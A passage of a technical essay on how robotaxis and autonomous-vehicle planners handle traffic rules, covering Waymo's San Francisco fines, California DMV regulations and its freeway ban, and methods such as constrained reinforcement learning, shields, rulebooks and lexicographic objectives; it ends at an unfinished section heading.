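Waymo pays fines when its robotaxis park illegally in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 from January to 19 July 2026. The weekly average rose from about 80 in 2025 to about 145 in 2026. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) reports $957,008 in fines since the start of 2025, or about $115 a ticket.

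According to The Washington Times (2025), Waymo said that most of the parking violations happen after a car drops off a passenger. A car typically stops in a restricted zone when it could otherwise stop only on a busy road or far from the passenger's destination. The car therefore treats the parking rule as a price, breaking it when following it would be inconvenient or possibly dangerous.

By September 2025, Waymo was making over a million passenger trips a month in California, so that year's San Francisco tickets cost it only about four cents a trip. The fines may not cover the harm to other people. In 2024, according to city data, Waymo's cars delayed transit workers by more than two hours in total by parking illegally or colliding with transit vehicles, and first responders also recorded lost time. The growing number of tickets does not prove that Waymo accepts them as a running cost,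 because its fleet grew too and the company says it is learning from the mistakes. But the fines alone do not give it a strong reason to stop committing violations.

### A notice with no fine attached

Until July 2026, police in California could not ticket a robotaxi for running a red light or making an illegal U-turn, because the law required them to issue such tickets to a licensed driver. Since then, officers have been able to send the robotaxi company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The California State Assembly's briefing *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says the notices began in January, but the statute made them depend on regulations that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did not finalise until 28 April.

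The officer records the alleged violation, the time and place, and the licence plate. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer reasonably believed that the car's driving presented a clear and potential danger of injury. California therefore separates violations from endangerment on the form. The DMV can also ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and distance from anything in its path.

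The notice carries no specified penalty, so it cannot act as a price. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752*, it does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may dispute it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, the DMV's spokesperson describes the notice as the start of a process in which the department reviews each incident and decides whether the company must fix something. If the company cannot fix it, or the violations continue, the department may restrict or suspend the company's permit.

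Whether the notices work as a prohibition in practice therefore depends on how readily the DMV takes that last step. State senator Dave Cortese doubts that the new rules will change much in the short term, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. The briefing also notes that the police need not send the DMV a copy of a notice, so the department may rely on the company to report its own violations.

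Until 2026, the DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit, and according to the briefing it used them against just two companies. In August 2023, after cars from the robotaxi company Cruise blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine, the DMV instead negotiated an agreement under which Cruise voluntarily halved its fleet. It took away Cruise's permit only that October, after a car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet and the company was accused of misrepresenting the crash. When officials hesitate to use a sanction because it is so severe, many violations have no consequence. The new rules therefore let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, its operating hours, the roads it may use or the weather in which it may drive.

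### Taking Waymo off the freeways

The DMV used its new powers on 11 November 2026 to ban Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

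The department called the cars an "imminent hazard". The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of its rules, defines this as a condition with a substantial likelihood of causing severe injury unless the state restricts operations before it finishes investigating. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but the order rests on the danger of serious harm, which is enough under that definition.

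To have the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations; it cannot pay instead. Losing the freeways costs the company money, but accepting that loss would not give it the right to use them. In Cooter's terms, the order is a prohibition, while the parking fine works much like a price.

The ban is broader than the fault that prompted it, since it also covers freeways with no roadworks. Repeating the existing rule against driving into closed lanes would probably not have been enough. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars for a similar fault in June, and the DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective action by the company. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo also suspended freeway service in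 other states, while its cars continue to serve surface streets.

### Costs and constraints in a planner

A planner can treat a driving rule as a cost or as a constraint. A cost adds to a trajectory's total, while a constraint rules out any trajectory that violates it, however low the total. Gerdes and Thornton (2015), in *Autonomes Fahren*, suggest using both. They put the protection of human life at the top of a list of constraints, but ask whether traffic laws belong on that list.

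Gerdes and Thornton draw their evidence from how people drive. Google's early self-driving cars waited at four-way stops while human drivers rolled through. Drivers on American highways commonly exceed the limit and would be surprised to get a ticket for going a few miles per hour over it. In cities, drivers cross into the oncoming lane to get around a double-parked vehicle, as in case L. Gerdes and Thornton conclude that people weigh traffic laws against safety, traffic flow and speed, and that a cost describes this behaviour better than a constraint does.

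Gerdes and Thornton note that drivers choose their speed partly by the likelihood and cost of a ticket. This seems accurate, but it does not establish how an autonomous car should drive. A planner that copied these drivers would slow down near speed cameras and speed up after them. Developers can avoid that by applying the same penalty for speeding everywhere, but then they must choose the penalty themselves, with the difficulties described in the previous section.

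If every traffic law is a constraint, the car in case L has to wait until the van leaves. Gerdes and Thornton consider letting the car break traffic laws when obeying them would conflict with protecting people. This exception would permit an emergency swerve but not a detour around the van.

### A budget for violations

A planner can apply a constraint to each trajectory. For a learning system, the usual counterpart is a constrained Markov decision process, a standard reinforcement-learning problem with limits added. Besides the reward, each step has a cost, such as 1 for every traffic violation. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return whose expected total cost stays within a budget $d$:

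$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Suppose a robotaxi can follow two policies. Under policy A it makes 10 trips a day with no violations, and under policy B it makes 12 trips with 4 violations. Its budget is an average of 1 violation a day. If it uses B on a share $q$ of days and A on the rest, it averages $4q$ violations and $10 + 2q$ trips a day. The budget allows $q$ to be at most 0.25, so the car makes the most trips, an average of 10.5 a day, by using B one day in four.

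To find this optimum, algorithms turn the limit back into a penalty. They subtract $\lambda$ for each violation over the budget and add $\lambda$ for each one under it:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The number $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier and cannot be negative. The learner improves its policy for the current $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ if the policy is over budget and lowers $\lambda$ if the policy is under.

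| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Score of A | Score of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10.4 | 10.8 | B |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | Equal |
| 0.6 | 10.6 | 10.2 | A |

At the optimum, a violation has a price of half a trip, which is what the car gains if the budget rises by one violation. This holds until the budget reaches 4, when the limit no longer constrains the car. The price follows from the budget and from how much the car gains from violations on these streets, not from a choice by the developer, much as the market sets the price of a permit when a government caps emissions.

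The multiplier alone does not produce the right mixture. At 0.5 the two policies tie, and any other value selects one of them. Suppose each update changes $\lambda$ by a tenth of the amount over or under budget, and the learner chooses A in a tie. Starting at 0.4, the learner uses B once, which raises $\lambda$ to 0.7. It then uses A three times, lowering $\lambda$ to 0.6, then 0.5, then back to 0.4. Over the cycle it uses B a quarter of the time, as it should, but a developer who stopped training at an arbitrary moment would release either A or B. A car running B would commit four times as many violations as the budget allows.

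### A budget above zero is a permission

In the example, each unused violation would mean half a trip fewer, so the optimal policy uses the full budget of one violation a day where violations save the most time, rather than reserving it for emergencies. A developer who sets the budget at 1 has therefore permitted one violation a day on average, regardless of the traffic code.

Only a budget of zero expresses a prohibition. In the example it leaves only policy A, and any penalty above half a trip would also have led to policy A. But a penalty and a zero budget have different effects if policies can approach zero violations gradually. Suppose a policy with $c$ expected violations a day makes $10 + \sqrt{c}$ trips. With a penalty of $\lambda$ trips per violation, the best policy has $c = 1/(4\lambda^2)$. A penalty of 0.5 gives one violation a day and a penalty of 5 gives one every hundred days.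 Eliminating violations takes a hard limit of zero, because the best policy under any finite penalty still has some.

Unlike a sum, budgets do keep the categories of wrong separate. A developer can allow one violation, no endangerment and no serious harm. Case L then falls within the limits, while E, P and H do not, and leaving the allowed violation unused does not permit the car to endanger a pedestrian. Like strict priority for safety, the limit on endangerment needs a threshold, or the car would have to stay parked.

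The car in the example averages one violation a day, but it has none on three days out of four and four on the other. Limiting only the average also breaks the independence axiom. The developer ranks A above B because B exceeds the budget, yet ranks a mixture of three parts A and one part B above A alone. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the need for such random mixtures to the fact that constrained problems break both the independence and the continuity axioms. A lexicographic order breaks only continuity, and under mild conditions it always has a best policy that needs no randomness.

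They add that the best policy in a constrained problem can depend on where the car starts. Suppose the budget is an average of 0.1 violations a trip, and the car only ever has reason to break a rule when a van blocks its lane and passing means crossing a solid line. The car may cross every time in a district where one trip in ten meets such a van, but only one time in ten where every trip meets one. Two identical cars could therefore stop behind the same van and act differently because they set out from different depots, even though the rule about solid lines doesn't depend on where a trip began.

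### Limits on probability

Since averages hide bad days, a developer may prefer to limit how likely they are. A chance constraint requires, for example, that the probability of any violation on a given day be at most $\delta$:

$$P(\text{at least one violation}) \le \delta$$

With $\delta$ at 10%, the car may use policy B on one day in ten and averages 10.2 trips a day. A constrained learner can handle this limit too, if the cost is 1 for a day with any violations and 0 otherwise. But a day with four violations then counts the same as a day with forty, so after the first violation, further ones that day use up no more of the allowance.

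A developer can also limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst share of outcomes. Suppose the worst quarter of days may average at most one violation per day. If the car uses B on a share $q$ of days, with $q$ at most a quarter, that average is $4q/0.25 = 16q$. The car may therefore use B on up to one day in sixteen, which gives an average of 10.125 trips. The smaller the share of worst days the limit covers, the closer it comes to forbidding B.

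As with the risk threshold in the previous section, developers must decide whether a probability limit applies to each manoeuvre, each trip or the whole fleet. They can also set a limit for the trip and divide it among the manoeuvres. For example, dividing a one-in-10,000 limit equally among twenty risky manoeuvres gives each a limit of one in 200,000.

### Shields

Budgets and probability limits shape a policy during training, but the policy may still choose a forbidden action on the road. A shield is a separate program that checks each action as the car drives and blocks those that would break a rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues set out the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Developers write the rule in temporal logic and build a simplified model of what the car and its surroundings can do. A program then finds the states from which the car can keep obeying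 the rule indefinitely, whatever the surroundings do within the model. The shield permits only actions that keep the car in those states.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a barrier across a closed lane and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 12.5 metres to stop. At 14 metres from the barrier, the policy's next action is to hold speed for another tenth of a second. The shield allows this because the car would still have 13 metres left. At 13 metres the policy's next action is the same, but it would leave only 12 metres, so the shield overrides it and brakes. The car stops half a metre short of the barrier. A check that blocked only actions leading straight into the barrier would have intervened in the last metre, much too late to stop the car.

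Unlike a penalty, the shield cannot be outweighed by other goals, so it will not release the brakes to save time. Developers only have to verify the shield, so it also works with a policy they do not fully understand. They can use the RSS distances as a shield that does not restrict the policy until a gap becomes too short.

However, the guarantee holds only inside the model, and the model needs correct definitions. Sisask and colleagues traced most of their policy's red-light violations to a mismatch between the training definition and CARLA's. A shield built on the training definition would have allowed those violations. A shield that only forbade crossing the stop line would also have missed the cars that drove around it in the oncoming lane.

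The shield must also recognise when a rule applies. Waymo's recall of June 2026 concerned software that failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. A shield that forbade driving into a closed lane would not have helped on those drives if it relied on the same software to identify closed lanes. After the freeway ban, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where someone directs traffic by hand, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes when the article appeared.

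Blocking an action helps only if the car has a better one available. Ma and colleagues' system replaces planned trajectories that break a rule, but it still did not achieve full compliance.

### When no action satisfies every limit

Every limit that developers add makes it more likely that the car will have to break one. Suppose a child runs out from behind the van too late for the car to stop, and the road is otherwise empty. The car will hit the child at 13 km/h if it brakes in its lane, but it can avoid the child by steering a metre over the solid line. With hard limits on both collisions and line crossings, the planner finds no valid trajectory, but as Gerdes and Thornton point out, the car must still do something.

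They describe a common solution, the soft constraint. Each limit gets a slack variable $s_i$, which measures how far a trajectory $x$ exceeds it, and each unit of slack adds a high cost $w_i$:

$$\min_{x,\,s}\; \text{cost}(x) + \sum_i w_i s_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x) \le s_i,\;\; s_i \ge 0$$

Here $g_i(x)$ is zero or negative when the trajectory keeps to limit $i$. If each weight is higher than its limit's multiplier, the planner uses slack only when no trajectory keeps to every limit. The multiplier is the most that the car could gain by exceeding the limit by one unit. In the example where trips rise with $\sqrt{c}$, no weight is high enough, so a developer cannot assume that a soft constraint will hold whenever it can.

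When slack is unavoidable, the weights determine which limit the car breaks. Suppose the penalty is 10 for each km/h of impact speed and 50 for each metre over a line. Braking and hitting the child at 13 km/h then incurs a penalty of 130, while swerving one metre over the line incurs 50, so the car swerves. But if braking would reduce the impact speed to 4 km/h, its penalty would be only 40, and the car would hit the child rather than cross the line. A higher weight on collisions narrows the range of speeds at which this happens but doesn't eliminate it. The exchange rates therefore return in emergencies, where they matter most. Developers can avoid them by ranking the limits and having the car break the lowest-ranked one, but they must then decide on an order.

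Another common answer is to stop. Under the DMV's draft rules, a car in trouble should reach a "minimal risk condition", defined as a stable and stopped state. Stopping works better on a quiet street than on a freeway, and it can fail even in a city. When a power cut in December 2025 put San Francisco's traffic lights out, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The city's dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and on one call they waited on hold for 53 minutes. Stopping may be cautious for each car, but a fleet that stops all at once can block ambulances.

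California's new rules also allow emergency officials to order robotaxi companies to clear their cars from an area within two minutes. If a similar rule applied on the street with the van and firefighters needed the street empty, the car would have to cross the solid line to obey. Nobody is in its way, and it could cross or stay without endangering anyone. But if both rules are hard limits, the car has no permitted action unless its developers have decided which one takes priority.

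## Ranking rules by priority

Developers can settle conflicts between rules in advance by ranking them. If obeying emergency officials ranks above staying to the right of a solid line, the car crosses the line when firefighters need the street. If protecting people also ranks above staying right of the line, the car swerves around the child who runs out from behind the van, even if braking would cut the impact to 4 km/h. Under the weighted penalties in the previous section, the car hit the child at that speed.

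The strictest kind of ranking is the lexicographic order introduced earlier, in which a lower concern counts only when all higher ones are tied. Each outcome $x$ gets a list of violations $v_1(x), v_2(x), \dots$ with the most important first. Outcome $x$ is better than outcome $y$ if there is a position $i$ at which

$$v_i(x) < v_i(y) \quad\text{and}\quad v_j(x) = v_j(y)\ \text{ for all } j < i$$

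The following table ranks the five cases in the street scene from best to worst. Avoiding serious harm has the highest priority, followed by avoiding endangerment, traffic violations, and delay, in that order.

| Case | Serious harms | Endangerments | Violations | Minutes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: waits | 0 | 0 | 0 | $t$ |
| L: crosses the line on an empty road | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P: squeezes past the pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
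| E: crosses and makes an oncoming car brake | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| H: hits the pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All five cases get different places. P comes ahead of E because both endanger someone but only E also breaks a specific rule. This order depends on the second column counting endangerments. If it contained the risks calculated earlier, 0.01 for P and 0.004 for E, E would come first.

If avoiding violations ranks above avoiding delay, the car waits forever behind an abandoned, broken-down van, even when the road is empty and it could safely cross the line to pass. Reversing the order would make the car cross the line to save one second, and run red lights on empty streets too. Neither order makes the car do what a sensible driver does, which is to wait for a while and then go round.

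### Rulebooks

One remedy is to treat being stuck and being late as separate concerns, so that the first can rank above lane-keeping and the second below it. Engineers at the self-driving company nuTonomy did this in an example using a rulebook, a more flexible kind of ranking introduced in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019).

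A rule in a rulebook is a function $r$ that gives every possible outcome a number, zero for full compliance and higher for worse violations. An outcome, like a trajectory in the earlier sections, includes what all other road users do. A rule can measure violations in any way, but Censi and colleagues prefer measures that still guide the car once it has to break the rule. For collisions, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can no longer avoid hitting someone still slows down. No outcome counts as impossible or forbidden, so the car always has a least bad option.

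The rulebook also sets priorities among its rules. For any two rules, one may rank above the other, both may have the same rank, or their relative priority may be unspecified. The priorities must be transitive, like the rankings of lotteries described earlier.

Under these priorities, outcome $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule $r$ with $r(x) > r(y)$, there is a higher-ranked rule $r'$ with $r'(x) < r'(y)$. In other words, wherever $x$ does worse on one rule, it must do better on a more important one. If every rule has its own rank, this gives the lexicographic order. If some priorities are left open, two outcomes may not be comparable, which cannot happen with the ranked lists in Hausner's theorem.

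A regulator might rank harm above endangerment, and endangerment above both violations and delay, without ranking violations against delay. Waiting and crossing the line on an empty road are then both better than the dangerous options E, P and H. Waiting and crossing are not comparable, because waiting is worse on delay, crossing is worse on violations, and they do not differ on anything more important. The regulator has therefore ruled out the dangerous options and left the manufacturer to choose between waiting and crossing.

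### Four ways to meet an obstacle

In Censi and colleagues' example, a car approaches an obstacle in its lane and can choose from four trajectories. Four rules apply, and three of them take only the values 0 and 1.

| Trajectory | Blocked? | Leaves the lane? | Too close to the obstacle? | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stops at the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b: passes inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
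| c: passes over the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d: as c, by a longer way | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The rule against being blocked ranks highest and the rule about path length ranks lowest. The rules for lane-keeping and clearance rank between them, but the order of these two is not settled.

Trajectory b is longer than a, but a violates the higher-ranked rule against being blocked, so b is better. Both c and d are better than a for the same reason, although they also leave the lane. Trajectory c is better than d because it is shorter and they are otherwise the same. Trajectory b is not comparable with c or d, because b is too close, c and d leave the lane, and no higher-ranked rule distinguishes b from either of them.

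Developers can complete the rulebook in two ways. If lane-keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and the car squeezes past inside its lane. If clearance ranks above lane-keeping, the order is c, d, b, a, and the car crosses the boundary. When the nuTonomy team gave both versions to the planner of its test car, a Renault Zoe, the planned paths differed in this way.

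Neither version leaves the car waiting forever, but the example includes no pedestrian. If the rule against being blocked ranked highest, the car would endanger someone to avoid staying behind the van. In the street scene, that rule has to rank below the rule against endangering people and above the rule against crossing the solid line. The car then crosses when the road is empty and waits while there is oncoming traffic. But if the rule against being blocked ranked above every traffic rule, the car could also drive along an empty pavement to get past the van, so developers have to rank the traffic rules individually. They also have to decide how long a van must stand still before the car counts as blocked.

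### Completing a rulebook without reversing it

Censi and colleagues allow three operations on an existing rulebook:

- Priority refinement sets a priority that was open, as in the two completions above.
- Rule aggregation merges rules of the same rank into one.
- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the others.

The operations for extending a rulebook provably never reverse a preference between outcomes that it already expresses. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook and let manufacturers complete it with these operations. If the published rulebook ranks waiting above squeezing past a pedestrian, every completed version does too.

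The guarantee holds only if new rules are added at the bottom. A manufacturer who placed "do not annoy the drivers behind" at the top could make E better than waiting. The restriction also means that higher-priority rules have to be added first. Censi and colleagues imagine an international rulebook to which each region adds local rules, such as which side of the road to use. If the international version already ended with passenger comfort, a region could add its rule only below comfort. The international version therefore has to leave out minor concerns, and manufacturers have to add those last.

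### Sums within a rank

When developers merge rules of equal rank, they may use any function that increases with each violation, including a weighted sum $a\,r_1 + b\,r_2$. This brings back exchange rates between violations of rules within the same rank. In another nuTonomy test, the car had to change lanes before a left turn, but a stationary vehicle prevented it from doing so early enough. The team summed a penalty for changing lanes close to the junction and a penalty for turning sharply, and the planned path depended on the weight given to the sharp-turning penalty.

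These exchange rates are less worrying than those in a single reward, because they apply only to concerns of the same rank. Suppose a developer gives violations and delay the same rank and treats one violation as equal to five minutes of delay. The car then crosses the solid line on an empty road if it expects to wait longer than five minutes. But if oncoming traffic never clears, the car keeps waiting, because safety ranks higher and no amount of delay can outweigh endangering someone.

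NuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen ranked groups. Each group would average about 17 rules, which developers would have to rank, add together or leave unranked.

### Ranking crashes by blame

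A rulebook can also distinguish collisions by who caused them. Censi and colleagues consider a car that must either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. They split the rule against collisions in two and rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane.

In one test, a planner was made to detect two vehicles that seemed to have suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared. The penalty for a collision was the car's expected speed on impact. When all collisions counted alike, the planner swerved into the oncoming lane, because the longer path left more room for braking. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority, it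 stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against traffic, at a higher speed.

The difference in speed was probably small. If the 12 metres were free road and the car braked at once, it would hit the vehicle in its lane at about 15 km/h. A path one metre longer would reduce that to about 12 km/h. But a strict ranking sets no limit on the additional harm. Suppose a cyclist is riding towards the car on the wrong side of the road, and the car can either hit the cyclist at 40 km/h or swerve into a parked car at walking pace. It would be at fault for hitting the parked car, so under these two rules it hits the cyclist, and the company avoids blame. But the German road traffic act gives human life the highest priority and makes no exception for people who break traffic rules.

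Developers can prevent this by ranking harm to people first, whoever causes it, and using fault only to choose between outcomes that are otherwise equal. Human safety also ranks first in the full rulebook that Censi and colleagues outline. There is still a case for considering fault, because the oncoming driver in the test had done nothing wrong and would have been safe if the car had stayed in its lane. Koopman and Widen's constraint, which forbids a car to steer into anyone who was not already going to be hurt, would also keep the car in its lane, without requiring a judgment about blame.

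The two ranked rules in Censi and colleagues' example cover what to do with a judgement of fault, but not how to reach one. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) supplies the distances and responses for that judgement, so the example does not fully capture RSS, as Censi and colleagues say it does.

### Ties that never happen

Finely measured quantities almost never tie, so the lower-ranked rules hardly ever count, as in the case of the parked car. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two trajectories with violations of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). The first ranks higher because it violates the more important rule by 0.001 less, even though it violates the other rule fifty times as badly.

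Their remedy is to sort violations into a few levels and compare only the levels. A developer might put 0.5 and 1 km/h over the speed limit at the same level and 10 km/h over at a higher one. In their main example, a vehicle has broken down in the autonomous car's lane. Avoiding a collision ranks above making progress, which ranks above staying in the lane. Collisions have levels 0 and 1, lack of progress 0 to 6, and leaving the lane 0 to 3.

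| Trajectory | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Combined number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes, gets furthest, does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The last column is 32 times the collision level, plus 4 times the progress level, plus the lane level. These weights reproduce the ranking exactly, like the large weights described earlier for outcomes known with certainty, so an ordinary solver can search for the lowest number. The usual alternative, solving one problem per rule while holding the results for all higher rules fixed, becomes slow when there are many rules. Halder and colleagues' solver samples many sequences of steering and acceleration, simulates each one, and moves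 its next samples towards those with low numbers. The planner treats the result of each sequence as certain, so the weights don't create a break-even chance of harm.

Using levels can also change which trajectory ranks higher. The third trajectory in the table makes slightly more progress than the second, so comparing exact values would put it ahead. But both fall into the same progress level, so the second ranks higher because it stays closer to its lane. The borders between levels are also arbitrary. If a level runs from 5 to 7, violations of 5.1 and 6.9 tie, but 6.9 and 7.1 do not, even though they are closer together.

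Halder and colleagues tested how much the levels matter on a simple mathematical system with eight ranked rules, whose exact optimum they could calculate. Over 10,000 random scenarios, the additional violation caused by the levels fell sharply as the total number of levels rose from 8 to 160. From about 40 levels on, dividing them evenly among the rules worked better than giving more to the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked rules. But the test measures how closely the levels reproduce the strict order, and levels were used because that order is too sensitive. With very many levels, differences as small as 0.001 would matter again.

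In their design, the car uses this planner only when it finds no trajectory that satisfies every rule. A human operator or a verification program should then approve the planned violation. If neither does, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

### Slack and cycles

Developers can treat two options as tied when they differ by less than a set amount, called the slack, instead of using fixed levels. This avoids arbitrary borders but can make the ranking circular. Suppose safety ranks above delay, risk is measured in chances of injury per 100,000, the slack is 1, and the car has three options.

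| Option | Risk | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 minutes |
| B | 0.8 | 10 minutes |
| C | 1.6 | None |

A and B differ by 0.8 on safety, which is within the slack, so they tie on safety and B beats A on delay. B and C also differ by 0.8, so C beats B on delay. But A and C differ by 1.6, which exceeds the slack, so A beats C on safety. Each option loses to one of the others, so none is best.

A planner that compares options in pairs and keeps the winner will then make a choice that depends on the order of comparison. If it compares A with B and the winner with C, it ends with C. If it starts with B and C, it ends with A, and if it starts with A and C, it ends with B. Neither strict ranked lists nor fixed levels ever produce such cycles.

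Developers can avoid the circle by measuring slack only from the safest option available. A has the lowest risk, B is within 1 of it and C is not, so the planner discards C and chooses B for its shorter delay. But if A becomes unavailable, B is the safest option left and C is within 1 of it, so the planner switches to the riskier C, even though it was not going to use A.

### Learning with ranked rewards

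A learning system can use the same idea. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give it several separate rewards, ranked from 1 to $m$. For each reward $i$, the system keeps an estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ of how much of that reward it will collect in future if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. It then repeats four steps:

1. With a small probability, which shrinks over time, it tries a random action.
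2. Otherwise it starts with all actions and finds the highest $Q_1$. It discards every action whose $Q_1$ is more than a tolerance $\tau$ below that. It does the same with $Q_2$ among the remaining actions, and so on down the list, and picks at random from those that are left.
3. It takes the action and observes the next state $s'$ and all $m$ rewards.
4. It moves each estimate towards what it has just observed:

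$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big(R_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in \Delta_i(s')} Q_i(s',a')\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves, $\gamma_i$ is the discount, and $\Delta_i(s')$ is the set of actions in the next state that the higher-ranked rewards have not ruled out. Without this restriction, the estimate for travel time would include time the car could save later by doing something unsafe.

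Suppose the car behind the van has learned these estimates for safety, legality and time:

| Action | Safety | Legality | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Cross the line | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Squeeze past the pedestrian | −10 | 0 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.5, the car waits, because squeezing past is eliminated on safety and crossing is eliminated on legality. If the tolerance is raised to 1, crossing is no longer eliminated on legality, and the car chooses it because it scores best on time. The tolerance therefore determines whether the car breaks the law, and the specification should make that choice explicit. A more general version of the method lets developers set a different tolerance for each reward.

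Skalse and colleagues prove that the method ends up with a lexicographically optimal policy under certain conditions. The numbers of states and actions must be finite, the rewards must be bounded, and the system must keep trying every action in every state. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of two actions, which developers generally cannot know in advance. (As printed, this condition excludes exact ties, and without ties the lower rewards would have nothing to decide. It makes sense if it covers only values that differ.)

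With a larger tolerance, the losses add up over a drive. The policy can fall short of the optimum for the highest-priority reward by up to $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99 and a tolerance $\tau$ of 0.01 per decision, the shortfall can reach 1, a hundred times the tolerance. If the safety reward is −1 for every serious injury, the policy could lead to one more serious injury, in discounted terms, than the safest policy.

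Unlike the budgets in the previous section, ranking does not require developers to know in advance how safe the car can be. The system finds the safest policy it can and then improves its speed. But it may be unsafe while it is learning, so training should take place in a simulator.

In tests with a performance goal and a safety constraint, the ranked methods generally did well against existing constrained methods. But in a grid world with unsafe squares, the safest method was a ranked one that never collected any reward, much like the parked car. In a simulated junction with dense traffic, all the methods, ranked or not, caused about as many collisions as a car that acted at random, although they learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues say that their methods "fail gracefully" here because they improve on the second goal when the first is too difficult. This would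 be dangerous in a real car, which should not learn to drive into junctions faster if it cannot learn to avoid collisions.

### Ranked goals in CARLA

More recently, *Beyond Scalar Rewards: Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Preordered Objectives* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) had better results with a car trained in the CARLA simulator to cross junctions without traffic lights. The paper ranked avoiding collisions and staying on the road first, then reducing risk, keeping to the lane, making progress and keeping the ride comfortable.

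For every goal and action, their system predicts a distribution of possible returns instead of an average. To compare actions on one goal, it builds an ideal distribution from the best return that any action offers at each point, from the unluckiest outcomes to the luckiest. It scores each action by how close its distribution is to this ideal. If two scores are within a tolerance of each other, the system treats the actions as tied and compares them on the next goal. It removes actions that lose on a higher-priority goal before it considers a lower-priority one, both when it drives and when it updates its estimates.

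The researchers compared this system with one of the same type that learned from a weighted sum of the same goals. They trained each version three times and tested it on three junctions not used in training, at three levels of traffic density.

| Traffic density | Success, weighted sum | Success, ranked | Collisions, weighted sum | Collisions, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.7% | 81.6% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
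| 0.75 | 51.3% | 67.9% | 47.2% | 31.4% |
| 1.0 | 43.4% | 63.7% | 53.8% | 35.3% |

The ranked system did better at every traffic density, and its advantage in success rate grew as traffic got denser. It still crashed in more than a third of the runs in the densest traffic, although avoiding collisions was its highest goal. Even with its goals ranked, the system still has to learn how to achieve them.

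The ranking alone also does not explain the improvement, which depends on how actions are compared and on the tolerance. When the researchers kept the same ranking but compared actions by the average of their worst outcomes, success in the densest traffic fell to 22.4%, about half the weighted sum's rate. With the original comparison and a tolerance of 0.4 instead of 0.2, success was 45.5%, hardly better than with the weighted sum.

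Abouelazm and colleagues prefer the version in the table, which applied the ranking both during training and while driving. A version that applied it only while driving had fewer collisions at every density, for example 13.6% instead of 17.5% in the lightest traffic. It left the road more often, but had fewer collisions and road departures combined. The researchers' own ranking puts safety before success, so the driving-only version should rank higher, unless the differences, which are about as large as the variation between runs or smaller, are due to chance.

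### Do people agree with the ranking?

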